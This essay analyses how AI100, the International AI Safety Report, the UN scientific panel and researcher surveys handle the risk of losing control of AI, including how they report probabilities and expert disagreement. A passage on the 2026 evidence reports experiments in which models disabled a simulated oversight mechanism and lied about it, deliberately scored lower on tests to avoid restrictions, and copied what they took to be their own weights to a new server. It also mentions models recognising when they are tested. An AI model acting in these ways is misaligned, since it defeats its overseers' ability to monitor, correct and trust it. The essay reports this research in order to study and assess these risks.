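According to Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026), Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the third panel, whose 12 members included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh. Walsh was also an author in 2021. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) notes that three of the report's authors work in Germany. Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the first panel was less geographically diverse than they would have liked.

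Smith lists the report's 12 takeaways, most of them about things that have already happened. The main advances of the past five years came from building systems with ever more computing power and data, an approach that is now running into limits on both. AI is transforming science, mathematics, software and the creative industries. Investment in it is unprecedented, a few American and Chinese organizations control the most advanced work, and the public has had little say. People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence. Governance is fragmented, with little agreement among states. Cybersecurity has become a major area of risk, because people abuse AI and because powerful systems might themselves cause harm. Military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts".

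The tenth takeaway is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention, so the panel apparently did not think it had to choose between the two. Smith's one-line version doesn't identify the emerging risks or their likelihood. "Emerging" could describe early signs of a problem in a laboratory or a danger already present outside it, and a government would need to know which.

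Still, this is a striking sentence for AI100 to publish, ten years after its first panel found no imminent threat and eight years after Grosz and Stone used the same phrase to dismiss general-purpose AI. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Wooldridge said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. These tools are not quite what Grosz and Stone had in mind, which was software that could both drive a car and fold laundry. But few readers of their 2018 article would have expected anything so close to it by 2026.

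The last takeaway is that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. In a talk on the report, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge returned to the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling one kind of model would go. This is a problem for the view that panels should keep to the near term, because that approach works best if experts can tell which developments are near. If something can go from science fiction to an emerging risk between reports, a panel that waits for evidence may not address it until after it has arrived. Constantin quotes the panel's warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

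### Why a panel might start with present harms

Experts can check their claims about a harm that is already happening by measuring it, which they can't do for a loss of control that has never happened. The 2021 AI100 report describes an Optum algorithm that health services used to decide which patients might benefit from extra care. The designers kept race out of the data but used each patient's predicted future cost as a measure of how ill the patient was. Among patients with the same medical needs, care for Black patients costs an average of $1,800 a year less, so the algorithm tended to rate them as healthier than they were. Anyone with the records can measure this gap, and the developers can have the algorithm predict something other than cost and measure the gap again.

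Attention is also limited. A panel has perhaps a year, a few dozen pages and a handful of headline findings that a minister will remember. How well it uses them depends on both the size of the harms it covers and how much its advice would reduce them. Suppose a flawed medical system is certain to kill 1,000 people, and a panel's recommendations would prevent a tenth of those deaths, saving 100 lives. Suppose also that a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a 1% chance of happening, and the panel's advice would reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value, from 1% to 0.999%. The expected saving is 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.001, which is also 100 lives.

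Two people who agree on the 1% chance of catastrophe can still set different priorities. One who thinks the advice would reduce that chance by a hundredth will put catastrophe first, by a factor of ten, while one who thinks the advice would make no difference, because nobody knows what to recommend, will leave catastrophe out. Much of the dispute over priorities is therefore about whether anything useful can be done yet, and a panel could discuss that openly even if its members couldn't agree on a probability.

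In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter addressed hypothetical risks and ignored the harms companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds attributes agency to the products, when the people who build and sell them are the ones accountable. The objection is to how experts describe the risk as much as to how often they mention it. A panel could answer much of it by specifying who would have to build, deploy and fail to supervise a system before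 anyone lost control of it.

The most developed case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. New methods may appear quickly, they argue, but companies must still turn them into products, and people and institutions must learn to use them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a system that followed its instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail at minor tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of important ones. They call the danger from a misaligned superintelligence speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero.

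For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means taking steps in advance to limit the damage when a harm occurs. Their examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, stronger technical expertise in government and better defences in fields such as cybersecurity. Most of these would help against a biased medical algorithm or a wave of AI-assisted fraud as well as a system that was slipping out of control, so a government that adopts them benefits even if the catastrophe never comes. The National Science and Technology Council made a similar argument in 2016, but Narayanan and Kapoor are much more specific about the policies.

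They concede that the overlap is incomplete. Some measures that make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, such as encouraging competition and releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A panel's advice on open release will therefore depend on how likely its members think such a system is, even if the report gives no probability.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is spreading as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. According to Constantin, the third AI100 panel found that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, which is about what the two would have predicted. But Stanford HAI says generative AI went from a research preview to daily use by a substantial share of the world's population in five years. Both can be true, since people can take up a tool long before firms reorganize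 around it. The safety argument, however, depends on institutions being slow and careful with powerful systems in particular, which neither finding measures. A fast-moving company could give an AI agent access to important computers well before the productivity statistics changed.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Critics often say warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then asked how concerned the participants were about various dangers.

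Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so frightening news about the future leaves less for the present. It also offers some reassurance that a panel can mention a catastrophic risk without making the public indifferent to other harms.

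The survey doesn't settle whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms within institutions. A survey participant can worry about both, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one subject cannot spend it on another. Research budgets, legislative time and the opening page of a summary are also limited. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following years of coverage. A test of the institutional argument would have to compare how panels and governments spent their time and money before and after catastrophic risk became prominent, and separate the effect of that prominence from everything else that was happening to AI in those years.

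There are signs that near-term and catastrophic harms compete for the limited space in a report. The House of Lords committee had complained that the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, and Bengio and colleagues made room for frontier risks in 2026 by dropping subjects such as bias and privacy. The first AI100 panel had done more or less the reverse. Neither choice is evidence that one subject displaced the other in public debate, because other bodies may have covered what was left out.

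In Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, Horvitz and Dietterich, who had both served on the 2009 panel, called for an even more intense focus on near-term challenges. They also wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, however small and distant they judged the risk to be. Putting present effects first while still studying catastrophic risk is close to Horvitz's original plan for AI100.

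A single method can also cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, as well as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. When experts answer the same questions about each risk, readers can compare the experts' views on familiar and unfamiliar harms, which they can't do when two communities publish separate reports.

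The technical problems also overlap. Optum's designers wanted to find the sickest patients, but they had their algorithm predict cost instead because it was easier to measure. This is a misspecified objective, the problem the 2021 panel had mentioned in its opening paragraph as a reason for new research on AI's foundations. Researchers who worry about loss of control are worried about the same kind of error in systems that are far more capable and harder to correct. The panel correctly presented the medical case as an example of discrimination but did not point out this connection.

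Putting present harms first is most likely to help with later harms when the later ones are larger versions of the same failure. An auditor found the fault in Optum's algorithm, which did nothing to hide it. Auditing a system that could recognize an audit and behave differently during one would require other methods, which experience with biased algorithms would not supply.

### How readers interpret an omission

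When a panel says little about a catastrophic risk, readers tend to conclude that it thinks the risk is small. This happened in 2016 with the first AI100 report. The panel had been asked about transport, schools and hospitals in North American cities, but two news stories put its brief remark about humankind at the top. GeekWire summarized the report as permission to put away "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* told readers they could forget about robot attacks for the time being.

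Two articles are limited evidence of public opinion, and the journalists kept some of the panel's time limits. The panel had also invited their reading by including a verdict. But informed readers also saw a problem. In remarks that gotcha! reproduced, Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too optimistic. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped found an institute concerned with existential risk, thought the panel might have dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He added that the claim about superhuman robots was controversial among AI researchers.

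The report also reached government officials who might act on its wording. Grosz and Stone say it helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and the reports that followed them. Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of the country's AI strategy. Neither example shows that anyone in government took a finding about the period to 2030 as a judgement about the longer term.

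Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that no report covers everything, and that a panel required to discuss every frightening possibility would never finish. But a panel can avoid most of the misunderstanding by explaining what it left out and why. The first AI100 panel did this for military uses of AI. The panel wrote in its preface that they were outside the scope because the study was about North American cities, and added that this was not to minimize the importance of monitoring them. It could have written two similar sentences about advanced AI after 2030 instead of its remark on superhuman robots.

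A standing study can also return to a subject it once excluded. AI100 did so with military AI, which is among the main findings of the 2026 report. That took ten years, during which armies began using the technology in war. Such a delay may be tolerable for a harm that grows gradually and that other bodies are watching, but it is much less tolerable for a loss of control that could happen between two reports.

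## The view that panels should report the disagreement without giving a number

Experts who cannot agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still write a joint report if they describe their disagreement and don't give a probability. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which has covered loss of control three times in less than two years without giving one. The UN's scientific panel has since published an assessment that doesn't give one either. Supporters think this is the honest approach when nobody has a reliable model of the risk.

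### Three editions and two updates

In November 2023, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Six months later, Bengio (2024) delivered an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for the next summit, in Seoul. He promised to treat disagreement among experts "with intellectual honesty". The 75 contributors jointly stated that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", about what AI could do, what risks it posed and how to reduce them.

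The UK government published the first full edition, with 96 contributors, in January 2025. It was already slightly out of date, because after the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. In a Chair's note at the front, Bengio wrote that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach, and he asked readers to remember that AI had advanced since the writers assessed the risks. He said the results were relevant to risks including loss of control, but that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. One advantage of a signed statement like this is that everyone knows whose judgement it is.

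Bengio then began to publish short updates between editions. In the first key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that October, Bengio (2025) explained that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. He warned that systems able to reason step by step and work alone for longer were making human oversight harder. A month later, in the second key update, Bengio (2025) described better methods for training and monitoring AI models, though he noted that it was often uncertain how well these methods prevented harm. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, followed in February 2026.

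### Who writes the report and who can object

Governments choose the advisers but not the writers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists one adviser nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies). The 2025 advisers came from the same 29 countries and the United States, which sent an official from its Department of Commerce that year but is not on the 2026 list.

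A team of just over 30 people writes the text. The advisers comment on a full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues say the team incorporated comments "where appropriate". Under the original procedures the Chair has the final say, so a government cannot strike out a sentence as it could in an IPCC summary.

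Those procedures also let advisers record a remaining disagreement in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report had a page headed "Differing views", but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists one in its contents. The advisers may have had no serious objections left by then, or they may have decided that objecting in public wasn't worth the trouble. The contributors to the 2025 edition still said that they disagreed on minor and major questions.

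When the writers describe disagreement about loss of control, they attribute the positions to "some experts" and "others" in the wider field. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was one of the writers in 2025 and 2026, and Stuart Russell was a senior adviser to all three editions. They have published very different views on the danger from advanced AI. The report lists both as contributors, but its section on loss of control does not state either man's position or whether working on the report together brought their views closer.

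### Loss of control in the three editions

The definition became a little stricter over time, and the description of expert opinion changed in ways that are easy to miss.

| Edition | Meaning of loss of control | Expert opinion on its likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it is so severe |
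| UK government, first edition, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it is so severe |
| Bengio and colleagues, second edition, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |

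The middle group's view of the risk went from "low" in the first version to "modest" in the second. In 2026 the writers merged that group with the people who think loss of control likely. The merged group could include people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 70%, so the newest wording is the least informative of the three. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the change, and they may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

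The writers have been much firmer about existing systems. In all three editions they judged that the AI systems of the day were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. They agreed on a finding that later evidence could contradict, which shows they were willing to commit themselves where they thought the evidence allowed it.

Bengio and colleagues also became more specific about what a loss of control would require. In 2024 they traced the disagreement partly to different expectations about society, such as what steps people would take to limit the risk and how well those steps would work. In 2025 they wrote that a loss of control would require much greater capabilities and the use of those capabilities to undermine control. The 2026 edition added the setting in which people deploy a system, including how critical that setting is, what the system can reach from there, and what it has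 permission to do. For example, an AI agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Companies and governments decide on access and permissions, so they can act on this part of the analysis without knowing the overall probability.

The 2026 edition also had more evidence to draw on. In one set of experiments, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

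Bengio and colleagues weighed these results against signs of weakness. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing, and agents lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. When models behaved in worrying ways, they usually failed at something basic or researchers caught them. Researchers also designed many of the tests to draw out such behaviour, so the results show what a model can do under pressure but show little about how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a real loss-of-control risk, which seems a fair reading of the experiments they describe.

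### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition

Bengio's team did not object to probabilities in general. For the 2026 edition, he wanted to give policymakers a better idea of the range of possible outcomes, so the team worked with the OECD on scenarios and with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies forecasts, on numerical predictions.

The institute's experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best score on the benchmark had reached 88%. The forecast was badly wrong, but readers could discover this within five months because it included a number and a date. They would have learned less from a statement that expert opinion on mathematical AI varied greatly.

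A second forecast is more relevant to loss of control. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI progress would speed up so much in the next few years that two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 had. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues write that automating AI research could hasten loss-of-control scenarios. So they reported the two groups' differing probabilities for a development that might bring the catastrophe closer, but nothing similar for the catastrophe itself.

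The OECD's four scenarios describe AI in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. In the first, AI systems still can't stay coherent over long and complex tasks. In the last, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad strategic goals on their own. The OECD compares each scenario to a historical example, from passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960, to DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster. It considers all four scenarios plausible and does not say which is most likely.

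Bengio and colleagues use the scenarios only to discuss capabilities. They could also have asked their contributors how dangerous each scenario would be. Two experts who disagree about whether progress will accelerate might agree fairly closely on the risk if it does, in which case much of their dispute would be about the speed of progress. If they still disagreed, the dispute would have more to do with how advanced systems behave or how well people would supervise them. A government would have learned more from either answer than from the present wording.

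### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly confirmed the members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The members serve in a personal capacity and include two people each from the United States and China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement.

The July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is blunter about loss of control than any edition of the Safety Report. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. It found that current oversight could not deal adequately with systems that pretend to share their developers' aims or recognise when they are being tested. It saw no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions,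 and warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel also thought the growing use of AI in AI research made loss of control more likely.

These statements indicate whether the risk is rising or falling, but not how large it was to begin with. A tenfold increase from one in a million brings a risk to only one in 100,000, while a doubling from 10% brings it to 20%, which would be one of the most serious problems a government could face.

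The panel also reported no disagreement among experts about loss of control, despite its mandate. It ended with seven examples of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. These included effects on jobs, environmental harm and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. Forty people from so many countries and disciplines probably did not all agree about it. The disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point allows for dissent, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone dissented or about what.

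The same panel handled economic forecasts much better. It reported that estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten, and it described a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others. The economists' median forecast for annual US productivity growth was about 1.2% by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology. A finance ministry can learn from this how far apart the experts are and what they disagree about. The panel gave no comparable account for loss of control, perhaps because it had no comparable survey.

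The co-chairs added their own views at the launch. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", which is close to what the panel had written. Ressa went further and said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high, a judgement about acceptable risk that the panel had not made. Many people will read only the press release and could easily take her statement for a finding of all 40 members. The United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

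### Loss of control as a research problem

The second Singapore meeting, in May 2026, produced a research agenda, so its participants had less need to settle how likely a loss of control was. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science" and propose to make it more empirical by measuring parts of the problem separately.

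Researchers can test whether an AI system can copy itself to other computers, resist being shut down or improve the software that surrounds it, and study how often and why it uses such abilities. The results depend on the model, its tools, the task and the budget, so they apply only to the conditions tested. Casper and Mindermann regard the findings so far as early evidence about individual abilities, and agree with Bengio and colleagues that current systems are not capable enough for a full loss of control.

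But they consider more ways it might happen, including the gradual transfer of influence to AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues set aside, and the deliberate release of highly autonomous agents. As an early sign of such releases, they cite projects in which agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. They report "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. Calling a fear credible implies that it is not negligible, but they do not say how many scientists share it.

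This research could settle some arguments about what AI systems can do. It will be less useful for predicting how they will behave once they can recognise a test. Casper and Mindermann say this problem has already undermined some evaluations, so they also want tests that are harder to recognise and clear red lines to show when a system has become too dangerous. Agreeing on a red line would be valuable even among people who disagree about when a system will cross it.

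### The case for leaving out a number

A single probability would suggest that the experts had a common method for estimating it. Bengio and colleagues say they don't, and list the lack of detailed models of the threat and of estimates of the uncertainty among the main gaps in the evidence. If the experts had agreed on 3%, for example, the figure might have been a compromise between people who thought the danger imaginary and people who thought it grave. Policymakers would then have quoted it as if somebody had measured it.

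The experts would also need to agree on how to define the event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, actionable definition and found too little support for one in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. But this is a better reason to define the event first than to never estimate its probability, and the 2026 edition's definition is probably precise enough to start with.

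Leaving out the number also makes a report easier for governments to accept. Advisers from China, India, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took part in the 2026 edition. A probability of catastrophe would have been its most quoted figure, and any government that disliked it would have had a reason to reject the rest of the report. Nobody has tested this, and the American absence in 2026 shows that leaving out a number doesn't guarantee support. Still, a country that has helped with an assessment will find it harder to dismiss the evidence later, including evidence about its own companies.

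Some governments have also acted without an agreed probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. These requirements are fairly cheap compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, so they make sense over a wide range of probabilities. Policymakers can write them with only a description of what could go wrong and under what conditions.

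### What "experts disagree" leaves out

More expensive measures are harder to justify in this way. Limiting the development of advanced AI could cost an economy a great deal, and whether it is worth the cost depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues write that understanding the risks will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but for loss of control they describe the severity fairly fully and say almost nothing about the likelihood.

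Their wording also leaves out how many experts hold each view. Suppose 95 out of 100 experts put the chance of losing control at 0.1% and the other five put it at 30%. The average is about 1.6%. If the sizes of the two groups are reversed, the average is 28.5%. A writer could truthfully say in both cases that expert opinion varies greatly. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, but the number of works cited doesn't measure how many people agree with them.

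Defenders can reply that a count of the contributors' views would mislead people in a different way. Governments and the Chair chose the contributors to cover subjects from labour markets to cybersecurity, and many have no special knowledge of loss of control. They are not a random sample, so a vote among them would be weak evidence of opinion in the field. This is a good reason not to take a vote and present it as the opinion of science, but a weaker reason to leave out counts that other people have made by better methods. AI researchers have been surveyed about extreme outcomes for years, and the 2026 edition already uses outside forecasts of AI's capabilities.

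Critics also complain that the writers don't explain why experts disagree. This complaint was fairer in 2024 than it is now. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about future systems, and they give two reasons why some experts think catastrophe is implausible. Some think AI will never become capable enough, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two reasons call for different evidence. Better performance on long tasks should worry the first group, but it need not worry the second until monitoring starts to fail.

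Neither edition records what result would change anyone's mind, which makes it hard to follow the debate from one to the next. According to the report, AI models became better at planning, recognising tests and undermining oversight between January 2025 and February 2026. Yet both editions contain the same sentence, that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". The new evidence may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have shifted everyone's views by about the same amount and left the disagreement as wide as before. A government would want to know which, since the second would mean that even the sceptics had become more worried.

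### One chair for two assessments

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. In 2023 he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI systems with no goals of their own. The 2026 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both include such systems among the safeguards that researchers should develop. A neutral reviewer might well have included them too, but Bengio has a stake in them.

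Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also contributed to the Safety Report before they joined the UN panel, so at least five of the panel's 40 members had worked on it. The panel cites the Safety Report's 2026 edition several times, including on AI systems whose behaviour departs from human goals. Casper and Mindermann, who had both worked on the Safety Report, describe the Singapore Consensus as a complement to it.

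The overlap affects how much confidence a reader should gain from the agreement among these documents. Suppose a panel is three times as likely to report a growing risk when the risk really is growing as when it isn't. Someone who starts with even odds should be 75% confident after reading one such report and 90% confident after reading two independent ones. If the second panel only repeats the first, the reader's confidence should stay at 75%. The real assessments fall in between, because most of the UN panel's members had no part in the Safety Report and the panel cites a good deal of other research.

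Bengio's defenders can point out that Arvind Narayanan, the other author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was a senior adviser to all three editions of the Safety Report. So was Thomas Dietterich, who sat on the AAAI panel that called radical outcomes unlikely in 2009. Ressa shares the leadership of the UN panel with Bengio. Few people are qualified to lead such an assessment, and most of them have opinions about AI risk. Readers can more easily allow for a chair's views when he has stated them openly.

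The wording of the two reports can't simply be explained by an alarmed chair either. Bengio has the most power over the Safety Report, yet it is the more cautious of the two. It includes the sceptics' arguments, and the 2026 edition no longer mentions the experts who think loss of control is likely. The UN report uses starker language, though Bengio is one of 40 members there and shares the chair.

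This is decent evidence that he has not used his final say to exaggerate the danger. The two assessments are still not independent, so a government that wants a second opinion on loss of control will have to get it from another source. AI100's 2026 panel had a different chair, but its summary did not specify whether the emerging risks included loss of control.

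## The view that experts' probabilities should be collected and published

A government that wants a second opinion can also turn to surveys and forecasting projects, which give numbers where the panels don't. They rely on elicitation, a set procedure for asking experts for probability judgements. Supporters argue that experts already hold views about the chance of catastrophe, and that policymakers should be able to see how far apart those views are. They don't claim that anyone has measured that chance.

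Some researchers publish their own figures outside any panel or survey. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These forecasts are hard to compare because their deadlines and conditions differ, and people who volunteer such numbers may be unusually worried. A survey can ask everyone the same question, including researchers who would never have raised the subject themselves.

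### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known series of surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, about a fifth, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two surveys. In 2022, 738 researchers replied, 17% of those contacted. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied.

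All three surveys asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was 5% each time. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents thus became slightly less worried over that period, even though the year by which they saw an even chance of such machines moved up from 2060 to 2047.

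Experts' forecasts often mix optimism and pessimism. In 2023, 64% of experts surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

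| Cause named in the 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

News reports often shorten these results to a 5% chance of extinction, but the questions also cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power to decide what happens. The results are therefore more relevant to loss of control than the headlines suggest, though nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% was for extinction.

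The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers to the first question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Most of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply. If none of the non-respondents would have given 10% or more, the share giving at least 10% on the first question would drop from 47% to about 7%. That extreme case is implausible, but the response rate alone can't rule out a large bias. Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025), which defends the method, gives better reasons to doubt that the bias is large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about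 extinction annoyed them.

The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried activists did not produce the result. This is her best evidence, but it also weakens the case for treating the answers as expert opinion, because a computer vision specialist who has barely considered those effects is an expert in a neighbouring field. Only about 10% of respondents said the effects had been a particular interest of theirs.

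### How the wording changed the answers

The median answer to the second question in the table, which mentioned control, was twice the median answer to the first. It should have been no higher, because any catastrophe that people cause by failing to control advanced AI is also one that AI advances cause. Different people answered each version, so the group's answers are inconsistent even though no individual contradicted themselves.

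The contradiction between the two medians is smaller than it looks. The share of respondents giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which could partly be chance. Because people favor round numbers, crossing 50% was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A government that treated the two medians as different levels of danger would be reacting to a difference of about one respondent in 25.

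Wording mattered much more for forecasts of timing. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would surpass people at every task by a certain year, while others gave the year by which the probability would reach a certain level. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years and the second group's in 17. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The experts probably don't have settled views about timing, since their answers to nearly the same question differed by 69 years.

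The most extreme result came from a test on members of the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reports that the institute asked them in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage. When they answered as one chance in some number, after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues think the effect may be smaller among AI researchers because of their quantitative training. That is plausible, but their surveys did not include the version with the lightning odds, so the size of the effect on researchers is unknown.

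Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey's framing exaggerates the danger. The objection has some merit, since people who have never thought about extinction may feel they should give an answer above zero when asked about it. Grace replied that half the respondents were asked about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.

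Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London took a different approach in their survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which included an open question about what worried them most (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the public debate. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Grace points out that the survey's response rate was 4%.

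The two surveys are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation. In Grace's own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the 11 scenarios listed. A researcher could also believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks while giving disaster a 5% chance, though it is less obvious how they would weigh those benefits against that chance.

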